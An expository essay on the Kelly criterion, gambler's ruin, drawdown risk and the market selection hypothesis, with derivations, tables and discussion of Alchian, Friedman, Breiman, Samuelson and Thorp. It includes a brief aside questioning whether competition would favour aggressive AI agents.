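# Risk of ruin, the Kelly criterion and market selection: do aggressive growth strategies win in the long run?

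## The claim that competition favours the most aggressive

In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition shifts wealth to agents who judge and act correctly and removes the rest. Economists first used it to defend the simplifying assumption that firms maximize profit. In a stronger version of the claim, competition removes every agent that does not pursue gain as hard as it can. Whether that version is true depends on what happens to aggressive agents when gains are uncertain and each round's winnings become the stake for the next.

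Suppose two gamblers each have $100 and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Both bet on heads, and each dollar staked wins or loses a dollar. One stakes everything on every toss, while the other always stakes a fifth of what he has. Expected wealth is the average of future wealth over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It grows by 20% a toss for the all-in gambler (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) and by 4% for the other, reaching $3,834 and $219 after twenty tosses. But the all-in gambler is broke by then unless all twenty tosses land heads, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts and leaves him with some $105 million. The other gambler's most likely result is twelve heads and eight tails, which leaves him with about $150.

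Some people do bet like the all-in gambler. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, most of them economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin. Eighteen staked their whole balance on a single toss, and 28% of the players went bust.

### What Alchian and Friedman thought competition selects for

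Two economists, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, gave the selection argument its best-known forms, but they disagreed about what survives. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that "maximize profit" cannot guide action under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes. When one choice has both a higher average and a wider spread than another, as with the two gamblers, he thought it was nonsense to ask which is the maximum. Competition can only reward results: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm has to do better than its actual rivals, whatever its motives and however badly they perform. He pictured thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. The travellers who happened to pick that road can keep going, and they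 look wise although they were lucky.

In 1953 Friedman set a stricter condition for survival than Alchian, who required only a positive profit. In a passage quoted in Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Friedman argued that a business prospers and gains the means to expand if its behaviour happens to be consistent with rational and informed maximization of returns, while any other business loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep funding it. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized returns. Blume and Easley, who coined the name "market selection hypothesis", trace the idea through Alchian, Friedman and Stephen Enke's work of 1951.

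Enke tried to close the gap between making a profit and maximizing it. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, quotes his argument that under active competition, only firms that have almost or completely optimized will, in the long run, earn even the normal profits they need to survive. Alchian had already rejected the claim that the two standards coincide under perfect competition, because he thought it hid an important difference behind a very implausible assumption. Luo's own model is closer to Friedman's view. Firms in it pick their output at random on entry, keep it fixed, and leave when their wealth turns negative. The survivors are those that happened to pick the profit-maximizing output and had the best technology and market conditions. Because output is fixed, firms never choose between a higher average profit and a less variable one. Later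 tests of the hypothesis in financial markets include that choice.

Neither Alchian nor Friedman wrote that the aggressive win. Alchian came closest when he remarked that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. This is clearly right over short periods. Suppose a thousand gamblers stake all their money on each toss and another thousand stake a fifth of theirs. After ten tosses, about six of the all-in gamblers will still have money, $102,400 each, while nobody in the other group can have more than $619. The richest players will therefore all be all-in gamblers. After another ten tosses, there is a 96% chance that all thousand all-in gamblers are broke.

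The question now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with some independence and may come to control budgets, trade or run parts of a business. If many of them compete for money, computing power and customers, one might expect the most aggressive to crowd out the more restrained, whatever their makers intended. Some writers on AI safety argue along these lines that natural selection favours selfish AI. This inference has the same form as Friedman's, so the same doubt applies to it.

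### Compounding, typical outcomes and the value of money

Wealth compounds when the result of one round becomes the base for the next. Without compounding, gains add up. In an example from the online tutorial *The Kelly Criterion*, a player with $100 who bets a fixed $1 on the 60% coin 300 times expects to gain $60. A player who instead stakes a fifth of his current wealth each time, and gets the expected 180 heads and 120 tails, turns the same $100 into about $42,000. But losses also do more damage when wealth compounds. Winning a fifth and then losing a fifth turns $100 into $120 and then $96, and the all-in gambler loses everything on a single tail.

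In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but does not let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected value, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Aggression wins here because a loss this week cannot shrink next week's stake.

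When wealth does compound, the logarithm is the natural tool, since it turns multiplication into addition. For the player who stakes a fifth, a win adds ln 1.2 = 0.182 to the logarithm of his wealth and a loss subtracts 0.223. With 60% wins, the average change per toss is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020.

This number is his growth rate, the expected change in the logarithm of his wealth per round. Over many independent tosses the share of heads settles at 60%, and with probability one his wealth compounds at this rate, about 2% a toss. His expected wealth grows at 4% a toss. The all-in gambler's expected wealth rises faster than anyone's, but his growth rate is minus infinity, because a single loss leaves him with zero wealth and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

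The gap between 2% and 4% growth per toss becomes very large over many tosses. Haghani and Dewey calculate the result for a player who starts with $25 and stakes a fifth of their wealth on each of 300 tosses. The expected final wealth is $3,220,637, but the median, which half of all players would reach or exceed, is $10,504. Only about four players in a hundred would reach the expected value, which is so high because a few very lucky players would end with enormous sums. A player with 210 heads instead of the expected 180, for example, would end with around $2 billion.

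Another reason to discount big wins is that extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper, translated into English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, proposed that people should weigh gains by their utility, meaning the benefit a person gets from them. He assumed that a small gain yields utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. Suppose someone with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin. He ends with 50 or 150, so his expected wealth is still 100, but the position is worth only √(50 × 150) to him, a little under 87 ducats. If he had started with 200, the same bet would have reduced the value of his position by only about six ducats. If he stakes everything, one of the two numbers under the root is zero, so the position is worth nothing to him.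 Bernoulli wrote that a man who does this "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain.

Bernoulli and Kelly both use the logarithm, but for unrelated reasons. Bernoulli used it to describe how people value money. Kelly insisted that his reason had nothing to do with how anyone values money. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. Much of the later confusion about whether an agent "ought" to be cautious comes from mixing up these two reasons.

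Not everyone has the degree of risk aversion that Bernoulli supposed. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, introduced a measure of risk aversion and also considered risks as a proportion of total assets, which is what matters when wealth compounds. Relative risk aversion, at wealth x and with utility function u, is −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which is roughly how sharply each extra dollar loses value as wealth grows. An agent with a relative risk aversion of 0 is risk-neutral and cares only about the expected amount. Logarithmic utility gives 1. For Bernoulli's bet of 50 ducats out of 100, a risk-neutral agent values the position at 100 ducats, the logarithmic agent at 87, and an agent with relative risk aversion 2 at only 75. On the 60% coin, these three would stake all, a fifth, and about a tenth of their wealth, respectively.

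### Four kinds of agent

Talk of aggressive and timid agents runs together at least four types, and they meet quite different fates with the same coin.

Hsieh and Barmish (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that a gambler who maximizes expected final wealth will stake everything on each toss if he has any advantage, however small, and that over many tosses he is then almost certain to be ruined. With a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, he has about one chance in 840 of holding any money after ten tosses. He still prefers this strategy because it gives him the highest expected wealth, 22% more than he started with.

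The Kelly fraction is the stake, as a share of wealth, that maximizes the growth rate. It is 20% for the 60% coin and 2% for the 51% coin. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a player who stakes this fraction will, with probability one, get ahead of a player who stakes any other fixed share, and stay ahead. If competition goes on long enough and wealth compounds, this timid-looking player is a far more dangerous rival than the all-in gambler.

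The third type of firm maximizes expected payouts to its owners, valuing money now more than money later. This is probably what most people mean by a profit-maximizing firm. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result of Dutta and Radner that firms maximizing the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. A simple example shows how this can happen. A firm bets $1 a round on the 60% coin, keeps a reserve of at most $5, and pays out everything above that. Five losses in a row are enough to bankrupt it, and any five tosses have about a 1% chance of all being losses, so such a run eventually happens. A firm that starts with the same $5 and makes the same bets but pays out nothing has an 87% chance of never going broke.

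The last case is the bounded agent, which soon gains almost nothing from further resources. Haghani and Dewey's players were bounded because the experimenters had capped the payout at $250. They told the players at the start that there was a maximum, but revealed the amount only when a player placed a bet that would reach it if it won. A player with $240 who bet the usual fifth would risk $48 to gain $10. A sensible player would stake $10 or less and stop after reaching the cap.

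A bounded agent is usually careful, but one that wants only a fixed sum can bet like the all-in gambler. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. If he is offered one toss of the 60% coin, he should stake everything he owns, since any smaller bet leaves him in prison even if he wins.

This is why "expansionist" and "reckless" have to be kept apart. An expansionist agent has a goal that more resources always help it achieve, whatever its attitude to risk. A reckless agent stakes more than the Kelly fraction. An agent that maximizes expected wealth is both, one that maximizes the growth rate is only expansionist, and the prisoner is only reckless. An argument that competition rewards wanting more therefore does not show that it rewards large bets, and evidence that large bets end in ruin does not show that wanting more is a disadvantage.

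The line between expansionist and bounded preferences is less sharp. An agent with relative risk aversion of 2 always prefers more wealth to less, but it would refuse an even chance of losing half its wealth, however large the finite prize for winning.

Recklessness is also hard to judge from the size of a bet without knowing what else the player owns. *Generalizing the Kelly strategy* (2016) treats a player with logarithmic utility who has 1 unit in the game and 1,000 units elsewhere, and who can bet on the 60% coin 25 times. His best opening bet is about 0.66 of the pot, more than three times the share he should bet if the pot were all he had. If only one toss remained, he should bet the whole pot. The opening bet is less than 0.1% of his total wealth, but it would look reckless to someone who knew only about the money in the game.

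## Expected wealth, growth rate and the Kelly criterion

Whether a stake is reckless depends on where the Kelly fraction lies, and for a simple bet it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a gambler stakes a share f of his wealth and wins with probability p. A win pays him r dollars for each dollar staked, and a loss costs him the stake. So a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + rf, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and his growth rate is

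g(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Staking a little more makes a win better and a loss worse. The growth rate peaks where the two effects cancel, which is where

pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiplying out gives pr − prf = (1 − p) + (1 − p)rf. Since p and 1 − p add up to one, the terms containing f combine to rf, which leaves

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

If this number is negative, the bet is unfavourable and the best stake is nothing.

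The numerator is the average profit per dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge, so the rule is to stake the edge divided by the odds. A large edge does not always justify a large bet. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, compares several bets that all have an edge of 14%. The Kelly fraction is 14% for a bet that wins 57% of the time at even odds, but only 2.8% for one that wins 19% of the time and pays five to one. He also describes a lottery in which unpopular numbers give an edge of 82.7%. A Kelly player with $10 million would buy only 65 one-dollar tickets, because most of the edge comes from prizes the player will almost never win.

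### The 60% coin at different stakes

For the 60% coin at even odds, r is 1 and the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with $100 and always stakes the same share of his wealth.

| Stake | Growth rate per toss | Rise in expected wealth per toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50% | 2% | $450 | $724 |
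| 20% | 2.01% | 4% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 30% | 1.47% | 6% | $437 | $33,930 |
| 40% | −0.24% | 8% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 50% | −3.40% | 10% | $3 | $1.4 million |
| 100% | minus infinity | 20% | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Expected wealth keeps rising as the stake increases to 100%, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of 20%. A gambler who stakes 40% has a positive expected gain on each toss. However, after five tosses with the usual three heads and two tails, he has 1.4³ × 0.6², or 98.8%, of his starting wealth. Although the coin favours him, he will lose nearly everything if he plays long enough.

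On this coin the growth rate crosses zero at a stake of about 39%. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that there is such a critical stake. With probability one, a gambler's fortune grows without limit if he stakes less than this and shrinks toward zero if he stakes more.

### Many small gains and losses

Investors usually face a stream of small gains and losses, and for these the growth rate has a simpler form. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Suppose each dollar at risk earns an average of μ a year more than cash, with variance σ². The growth rate over and above cash is then

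g(f) = μf − ½σ²f².

The growth rate is the drift μ times the stake f, minus half the variance σ² times the stake squared. It peaks at the Kelly fraction, f = μ/σ², where it equals μ²/(2σ²), and falls back to zero at twice that stake. The formula is exact when wealth moves continuously, as in the standard model of share prices. On the 60% coin, wealth moves in large jumps, so the break-even stake is 39% rather than 40%.

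Suppose shares beat cash by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, so that the variance is 0.04. The Kelly investor holds shares worth 1.25 times his wealth, borrowing a quarter of his wealth to do so, and his wealth grows 3.1% a year faster than cash. An investor who holds 2.5 times his wealth in shares has expected wealth that grows 12.5% a year faster than cash, but his growth rate is no better than that of cash.

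Expected wealth grows at rate μf, which exceeds the growth rate of typical wealth by half the variance. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* models the logarithm of wealth as a substance that drifts and spreads. In that model, typical wealth depends only on the drift, but the spread also raises mean wealth because the luckiest outcomes are so large. As the stake approaches the bettor's entire wealth, the drift goes to minus infinity, but the spread grows even faster, so mean wealth still rises.

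### Growth as information

Kelly was writing about communication, and he described a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams before anyone else hears them. The gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire carries no errors, he bets all his money on every game and doubles it each time, so his growth rate in logarithms to base 2 is 1 per game.

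Now let the wire garble 40% of the results. Betting on what he hears is the same as betting on the 60% coin, and his best growth rate, again to base 2, is

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029,

so his money doubles about every 34 games. (This is the 2.01% in the table, in other units.) It is also the number of bits per game that the wire transmits according to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had given that rate a meaning only for messages in a suitable code. Kelly showed that it is also the fastest rate at which a gambler can make his money grow from what he hears. Thorp (2006) recalls that Shannon introduced him to the paper in 1960, shortly after he had worked out the mathematics of card counting in blackjack, and that he then used the rule in actual play.

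With more than two possible outcomes, and a bookmaker who takes no cut, the Kelly gambler spreads his whole wealth over the outcomes in proportion to how likely he thinks they are. He ignores the posted odds completely. *KellyBench*, a benchmark in which language models bet on football matches, uses a formula that explains why this works. As Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) write it,

growth rate = D(truth, odds) − D(truth, beliefs),

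where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the odds count as a set of probabilities too. The gambler's money grows only if his beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are. Someone who takes the 60% coin for a 70% coin will stake 40%, and his beliefs turn out to be slightly further from the truth than the even odds, which is why he loses 0.24% a toss.

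When the bookmaker does take a cut, the Kelly gambler keeps some money back, and he may also place bets that lose money on average. Suppose horse A wins half the time, horse B 30% and horse C 20%, and a winning dollar returns $3 on A or B and $2.50 on C. A dollar on B returns 90 cents on average, so a gambler who maximizes expected wealth would not bet on it. Kelly's method still puts 10% of the gambler's wealth on B and 30% on A, and keeps 60% in hand. The bet on B pays off in some of the races where A loses, and it raises the growth rate to 6.9% a race, against 5.9% for the best bet on A alone.

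### What Breiman proved

Kelly had compared his gambler only with rivals who always stake the same shares of their wealth, and left open whether a cleverer system might do better. The mathematician Leo Breiman settled most of this question. He allowed rivals to change their bets at any time based on anything that had happened so far.

A rival's shortfall in each round is the Kelly player's expected gain in the logarithm of wealth minus the rival's. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the rival's strategy is essentially different from Kelly's, and Breiman proved that the ratio of the Kelly player's wealth to the rival's then almost surely tends to infinity. This requires that the rival never risk everything, since a rival who does will usually go broke. Someone who stakes 30% for the first hundred tosses and then 20%, the Kelly stake, ever after is not essentially different, because his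 total shortfall never exceeds about 0.54. If early luck puts him ahead after those hundred tosses, he stays ahead for good.

Breiman also showed that the average ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly player's never ends up above one. This holds even for the all-in gambler, despite his enormous expected wealth. Twenty heads in a row leave him with about 27,000 times as much as a Kelly player betting on the same tosses, but the chance of twenty heads is about one in 27,000, and a single tail leaves him with nothing. The average ratio is therefore exactly one.

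His other main result is that, as the target wealth grows, no strategy essentially different from Kelly's reaches it in a shorter expected time. Turning $100 into $1 million on the 60% coin takes roughly 460 tosses at the Kelly stake of 20%, and more than 600 at either 10% or 30%.

The best strategy is harder to find when the target is nearby. If a player has a fixed number of tosses in which to reach some sum, the Kelly strategy does not give the best chance of success, although its chance gets arbitrarily close to the best as the number of tosses grows. Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a nearby target in the shortest expected time. He conjectured that the player should bet the Kelly fraction until close enough to the target, and then stake exactly what is needed to reach it.

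These theorems assume that rounds are independent, the player knows the probabilities, the odds stay fixed, money divides into arbitrarily small amounts, and someone with unlimited funds accepts every bet. The player's own stakes therefore never move the odds, whereas they would in a market where bettors set the prices. Kelly added that the player must be able to reinvest his profits and vary the size of his bets. The theorems assume that he spends none of his winnings. The result about time also requires a technical condition on the possible gains, which Breiman says ordinary games usually satisfy.

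It can take a very long time before the Kelly player is almost certain to be ahead. Suppose he stakes the Kelly fraction of 20% and another gambler stakes 10% on the same tosses of the 60% coin. The Kelly player has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and about 94% after 1,000. It takes some 2,100 tosses to reach 99%. If his rival stakes more than he does, he is behind after the first toss 60% of the time. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) finds that the wait is also long for risky investments, such as many business ventures and undiversified speculation in shares, but that a moderate number of rounds can be enough for low-risk ones.

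### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule for decades without disputing the theorems. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he granted that a player who maximizes the growth rate is "virtually certain" to end up richer than his rivals if the sequence is long. He rejected the "false corollary" that this strategy must then be the best one, or nearly the best, for any long but finite number of rounds. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), written in words of one syllable, begins with the same concession that the growth maximizer will almost always "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

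Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), writing about long sequences of favourable bets, had already given a reason to turn down a strategy that is almost certain to win. The loss is improbable but can be very great, and how much it should count depends on the person's utility function.

In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors, Harriet, Dick and Tom. They can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a stock that in each period either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, with equal probability. Harriet has a relative risk aversion of 2, Dick has logarithmic utility and so holds the Kelly fraction, and Tom has a relative risk aversion of one half. Each starts with $100 and keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock for twenty periods.

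| Investor | Share in stock | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet | 2/9 | $2,671 | $8,674 |
| Dick | 1/2 | $8,674 | $752,000 |
| Tom | all | $100 | $353 million |

Tom holds exactly twice the Kelly fraction, so his growth rate is zero. Ziemba writes that he will eventually go bankrupt. His wealth cannot reach zero in this game, but it will eventually fall below any given positive level. After twenty periods, Dick has about a 94% chance of being ahead of Tom and a 75% chance of being ahead of Harriet.

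Suppose Dick points this out and persuades Harriet to hold half her wealth in stock too. By her utility function, one period of the gamble is now worth $100 to her, the same as holding cash, whereas her own choice of two-ninths was worth $111. Tom also loses a tenth of the value of his position if he copies Dick. The loss compounds with each period. After twenty periods of Dick's strategy, each of them is as badly off as if they had thrown away 88% of their money at the start and invested the rest as they preferred. This is why Samuelson could say that for such investors the growth-maximizing strategy is never even a good approximation.

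He also considered utility functions with an upper limit, similar to those of the bounded agents described earlier. If the utility of having nothing is also finite, betting a fixed share of wealth is never optimal. The best strategy usually takes more risk than the Kelly player when wealth is low and less when it is high.

### What happens and what to want

None of this refutes Kelly, who said in 1956 that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. His theorem is about whose wealth will be larger in an endless game. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, made the same distinction. He thought it unobjectionable to say that one investor does better than another in the long run if there almost surely comes a time after which the first is always richer. But he added that this does not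 determine what an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should do.

Samuelson was arguing against the stronger claim that everyone ought to bet this way. According to Ross (1999), some had suggested that any other choice would be irrational because growth maximizers almost surely win. Samuelson seems plainly right to reject that claim, and Ziemba, who defends the Kelly rule and has bet by it, accepts his points as theoretically correct. Ziemba illustrates one of them with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A Kelly player starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. In a thousand runs the median result was $17,269, but 130 runs ended with no gain, and the worst left only $18.

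One could try to defend the stronger claim by saying that people should care about their growth rate rather than their final wealth. Markowitz pointed out that the Kelly rule is then the best one in the long run. But Samuelson thought the criterion arbitrary, and rivals are easy to find. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the growth rate by the standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth. On the 60% coin, this measure favours ever smaller stakes and, in the limit, no bet at all. These criteria express different attitudes to risk, so the choice between them cannot be settled mathematically.

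Tom may be rational, and he may not regret his choice even when he is poor, since he knew the odds and accepted them. But if competition works through wealth, neither matters for selection, because almost every Tom ends up with less wealth than almost every Dick.

Harriet also falls behind Dick, but her wealth swings less than his. Markowitz advised cautious investors never to exceed the Kelly fraction, because beyond it their wealth swings more in the short run and, almost surely, grows no faster in the long run.

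## Ruin, losses along the way and the cost of betting too much

Ruin is a loss of wealth from which an agent never recovers, and writers on gambling use the word in three senses. An agent can lose its last dollar, as the all-in gambler does on his first tail. It can have too little money left to continue, because the casino sets a minimum bet or a lender demands repayment. Or its wealth can shrink toward zero without ever reaching it. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, uses this last sense for gamblers who bet a share of their wealth. A gambler is ruined in this sense if, for any positive amount, however small, the probability that he holds no more than that amount tends to one as the betting continues.

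A Kelly gambler never stakes all his money on a bet he could lose, so no single loss can take everything he has. His wealth doesn't shrink toward zero over time either, because his growth rate is positive. But his balance can fall too low for him to make the minimum bet. If he brings $25 to a table with a $5 minimum and bets a fifth of his balance on the 60% coin, one loss leaves him with $20, and a fifth of that is only $4. In Haghani and Dewey's game the smallest bet was one cent, so a player could stake a fifth of his balance until he had less than five cents. A player who lost every bet from the start would reach that point after 28 losses, and the chance that a Kelly player ever falls that low is at most about one in 500. Thorp notes that the risk is negligible whenever the minimum is small compared with the starting sum.

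These distinctions hardly matter for an agent with a negative growth rate, because its wealth will eventually fall below any minimum, however low. From here on, ruin means reaching a level of wealth, zero or higher, from which an agent cannot continue, and a drawdown means a smaller fall.

### Staking the same amount every time

Many gamblers stake a fixed amount rather than a fixed share, and for them zero is a real danger. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, works out how large it is. A gambler has i units, bets one unit at a time, and wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Let P(i) be his chance of reaching N units before he runs out. After one bet he has either i + 1 units or i − 1, so

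P(i) = p·P(i + 1) + q·P(i − 1).

Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i − 1)).

Each extra unit therefore improves his chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it. On the 60% coin that ratio is 2/3. The improvements have to add up to one between zero units, where he has already lost, and N units, where he has already won. Summing the series gives

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N).

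If he never stops, N grows without limit. With a favourable coin, the denominator then tends to one, and his chance of eventual ruin is (q/p)^i. With a fair or unfavourable coin, ruin is certain.

A gambler with ten units and the 60% coin thus has a (2/3)^10 chance of ruin, about 1.7%. With five units it is 13%, and with one unit it is two in three. Doubling the reserve squares the chance of ruin, so adding to the reserve reduces the risk quickly when the edge is large but slowly when it is thin. With a 51% coin, a gambler with ten units has a 67% chance of ruin and needs about a hundred units to reduce it to 1.7%. Sigman applies the same formula to an insurer that earns a dollar a day and on some days has to pay a $2 claim.

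The weakness of a fixed stake is that it doesn't adjust to gains and losses. The gambler with ten units begins by staking 10% of his wealth, which is half the Kelly fraction. After losing eight units, he is staking 50%. If he wins instead, his stake soon becomes a trivial share of his fortune, which still grows by only a fifth of a unit per toss on average. The smallest possible stake gives the lowest chance of ruin but also, as Thorp points out, the lowest expected gain.

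Some gamblers raise their stakes when they win but do not cut them when they lose, and this is worse. Suppose a gambler sets his stake at a fifth of his wealth after every win and keeps it there while he is losing, so that five losses in a row bankrupt him. After any win there is a 1% chance that the next five tosses are all tails, so he is certain to go broke eventually, even though the coin is biased in his favour and he stakes the Kelly fraction after every win. A Kelly gambler who cuts his stake after each loss has about a third of his money left after the same five tosses.

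### How far a growing fortune can fall

For gamblers who stake a constant share of their wealth, a similar calculation applies the gambler's ruin formula to the logarithm of wealth instead of to wealth itself.

Take the case of many small gains and losses. The growth rate is g = μf − ½σ²f², and the variance of the logarithm of wealth is v = σ²f² a year. Now cut time into moments so short that the logarithm moves up or down by only a tiny step h in each. For the steps to have the right average and variance, the chance of a step up must exceed the chance of a step down by hg/v. The ratio of the two chances, which plays the part of q/p, is then

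(1 − hg/v) / (1 + hg/v) ≈ e^(−2hg/v).

To fall to a fraction x of his starting wealth, the gambler has to go down ln(1/x)/h steps, and this number plays the part of his reserve i. Raising the ratio to that power makes h disappear, and the chance of ever falling that far is

x^(2g/v).

If he stakes c times the Kelly fraction, then f = cμ/σ². Substituting this gives g = (c − c²/2)μ²/σ² and v = c²μ²/σ², so 2g/v = 2/c − 1. The result is

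chance of ever falling to a fraction x = x^(2/c − 1).

The drift μ and the variance σ² cancel out, so a good bet and a mediocre one carry the same risk of a given drawdown if the gambler stakes the same multiple c of the Kelly fraction on each. The formula holds for c below 2, and the drawdown is certain when c is 2 or more.

| Stake | Growth rate, as a share of the maximum | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
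|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Kelly | 44% | 1 in 128 | 1 in 10 million |
| Half Kelly | 75% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Kelly | 100% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| One and a half times Kelly | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| Twice Kelly | 0% | certain | certain |

Betting half the Kelly fraction gives the same growth rate as betting one and a half times it, but the larger stake is over six times as likely to halve the gambler's money. Thorp also gives the chance of doubling one's money before halving it as two in three at full Kelly and eight in nine at half Kelly. The chances of halving are slightly lower on the 60% coin, where wealth moves in jumps.

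The risk in the Kelly row is greater than it looks, because the same odds apply again each time the gambler's fortune reaches a new record. In the time it takes that record to double, there is an even chance that his fortune will fall to half its latest record. At half Kelly the chance is about one in four. With either strategy, a gambler who keeps playing will eventually suffer such a loss, even though his wealth grows without limit.

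Such a gambler can also need a very long time to be safely ahead. If an investment grows at 10% a year when the investor stakes the Kelly fraction, Thorp calculates that the investor needs 80 years to be 98% sure of having more than he started with. By the same formula, an investor who stakes half that fraction needs about 36 years.

### Careful agents with wrong estimates

An agent that follows the Kelly rule exactly can overbet without any taste for risk if it misjudges the odds. For example, if the gambler mistakes the 60% coin for a 70% coin, he stakes 40% of his wealth on each toss. He believes that his wealth will grow by about 8% a toss and that $100 will typically become about $375,000 after 100 tosses, but the typical result is $78.

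Mistakes like this are easy to make. A quarter of the people who watch the 60% coin for twenty tosses will see at least fourteen heads, and anyone who takes that frequency as the true probability will stake 40% or more. Underestimating the chance of heads does less harm. Someone who thinks it is 55% stakes 10% and still gets three quarters of the maximum growth rate. Someone who thinks the coin is fair doesn't bet and loses nothing.

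Thorp compares three investors whose estimates of an investment's edge may be right, too high or too low. In the table, 100% is the growth rate a Kelly investor would get if the estimate were correct.

| Stake, relative to the estimated Kelly fraction | True edge is half the estimate | Estimate is right | True edge is one and a half times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | 75% | 125% |
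| Equal | 0% | 100% | 200% |
| One and a half times | −75% | 75% | 225% |

If the three cases in this table were equally likely, the full Kelly stake would still have the highest average growth rate, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The table alone therefore doesn't justify staking less than Kelly, though the half-Kelly investor does grow in all three cases. The case for staking less because of estimation error is strongest when estimates are more often too high than too low, and Thorp gives good reasons to think they are. An investor who searches past prices for patterns will find some that were only luck. Exceptional returns tend to fall back toward the average, and a system that really works attracts money until its advantage shrinks.

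A small rise in borrowing costs has a similar effect. Thorp assumes that American shares return 11% a year with a standard deviation of 15%. If an investor can borrow at 6%, under the Kelly rule he should hold shares worth 2.2 times his wealth. If borrowing costs 8%, the figure drops to 1.3. If he pays 8% but still holds 2.2 times his wealth in shares, his wealth will grow at 9.1% a year, which is less than the 9.9% he would get without borrowing.

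### Why professionals stake less than the formula says

In 1994 Thorp tested a sports betting system with a $50,000 bankroll. He set his stakes with the Kelly formula but deliberately used low estimates of his advantage. After 101 days he had made $123,000, about $34,000 more than those estimates implied. He attributes the extra partly to luck and partly to the low estimates. He was never more than a few thousand dollars behind.

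In 1997, Thorp's colleague Art Quaife worked out the Kelly portfolio for a company from 63 months of prices. With no limit on borrowing, the portfolio would have held shares worth twenty times the company's capital, including 12.6 times its capital in a fund that tracked the S&P 500. The index fell 23% in a single day in October 1987, and on another such day the company would have lost almost three times its capital on that fund alone. Thorp writes that choosing this portfolio would have been foolish, since the prices came from the greatest bull market in history and nobody can rebalance continuously during a crash. The company's board was instead advised to hold shares worth twice its capital.

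Benter (1994), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, reports five profitable years of betting with a computer model. To avoid trusting his own estimates too much, he combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, which usually pulls an overconfident estimate back toward the odds and so reduces the stake. He had learned how much his results depended on accurate estimates when he and his partner lost $120,000 by the end of their first season in Hong Kong. Fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, protects against the remaining error.

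In Thorp's experience with blackjack teams and investors, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it, and willingly give up a quarter of their growth rate for the comfort of smaller drawdowns. That seems a reasonable trade for anyone who might otherwise quit after a bad run and miss the later growth.

### What people did with a 60% coin

Unlike Thorp's cautious bettors, most of the 61 players in Haghani and Dewey's experiment had not spent years thinking about stake sizes, although they were trained in finance. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and one of these only broke even while another barely doubled their money. The players started with $25 and had time for about 300 tosses, and the instructions stated in bold type that the coin would land heads 60% of the time.

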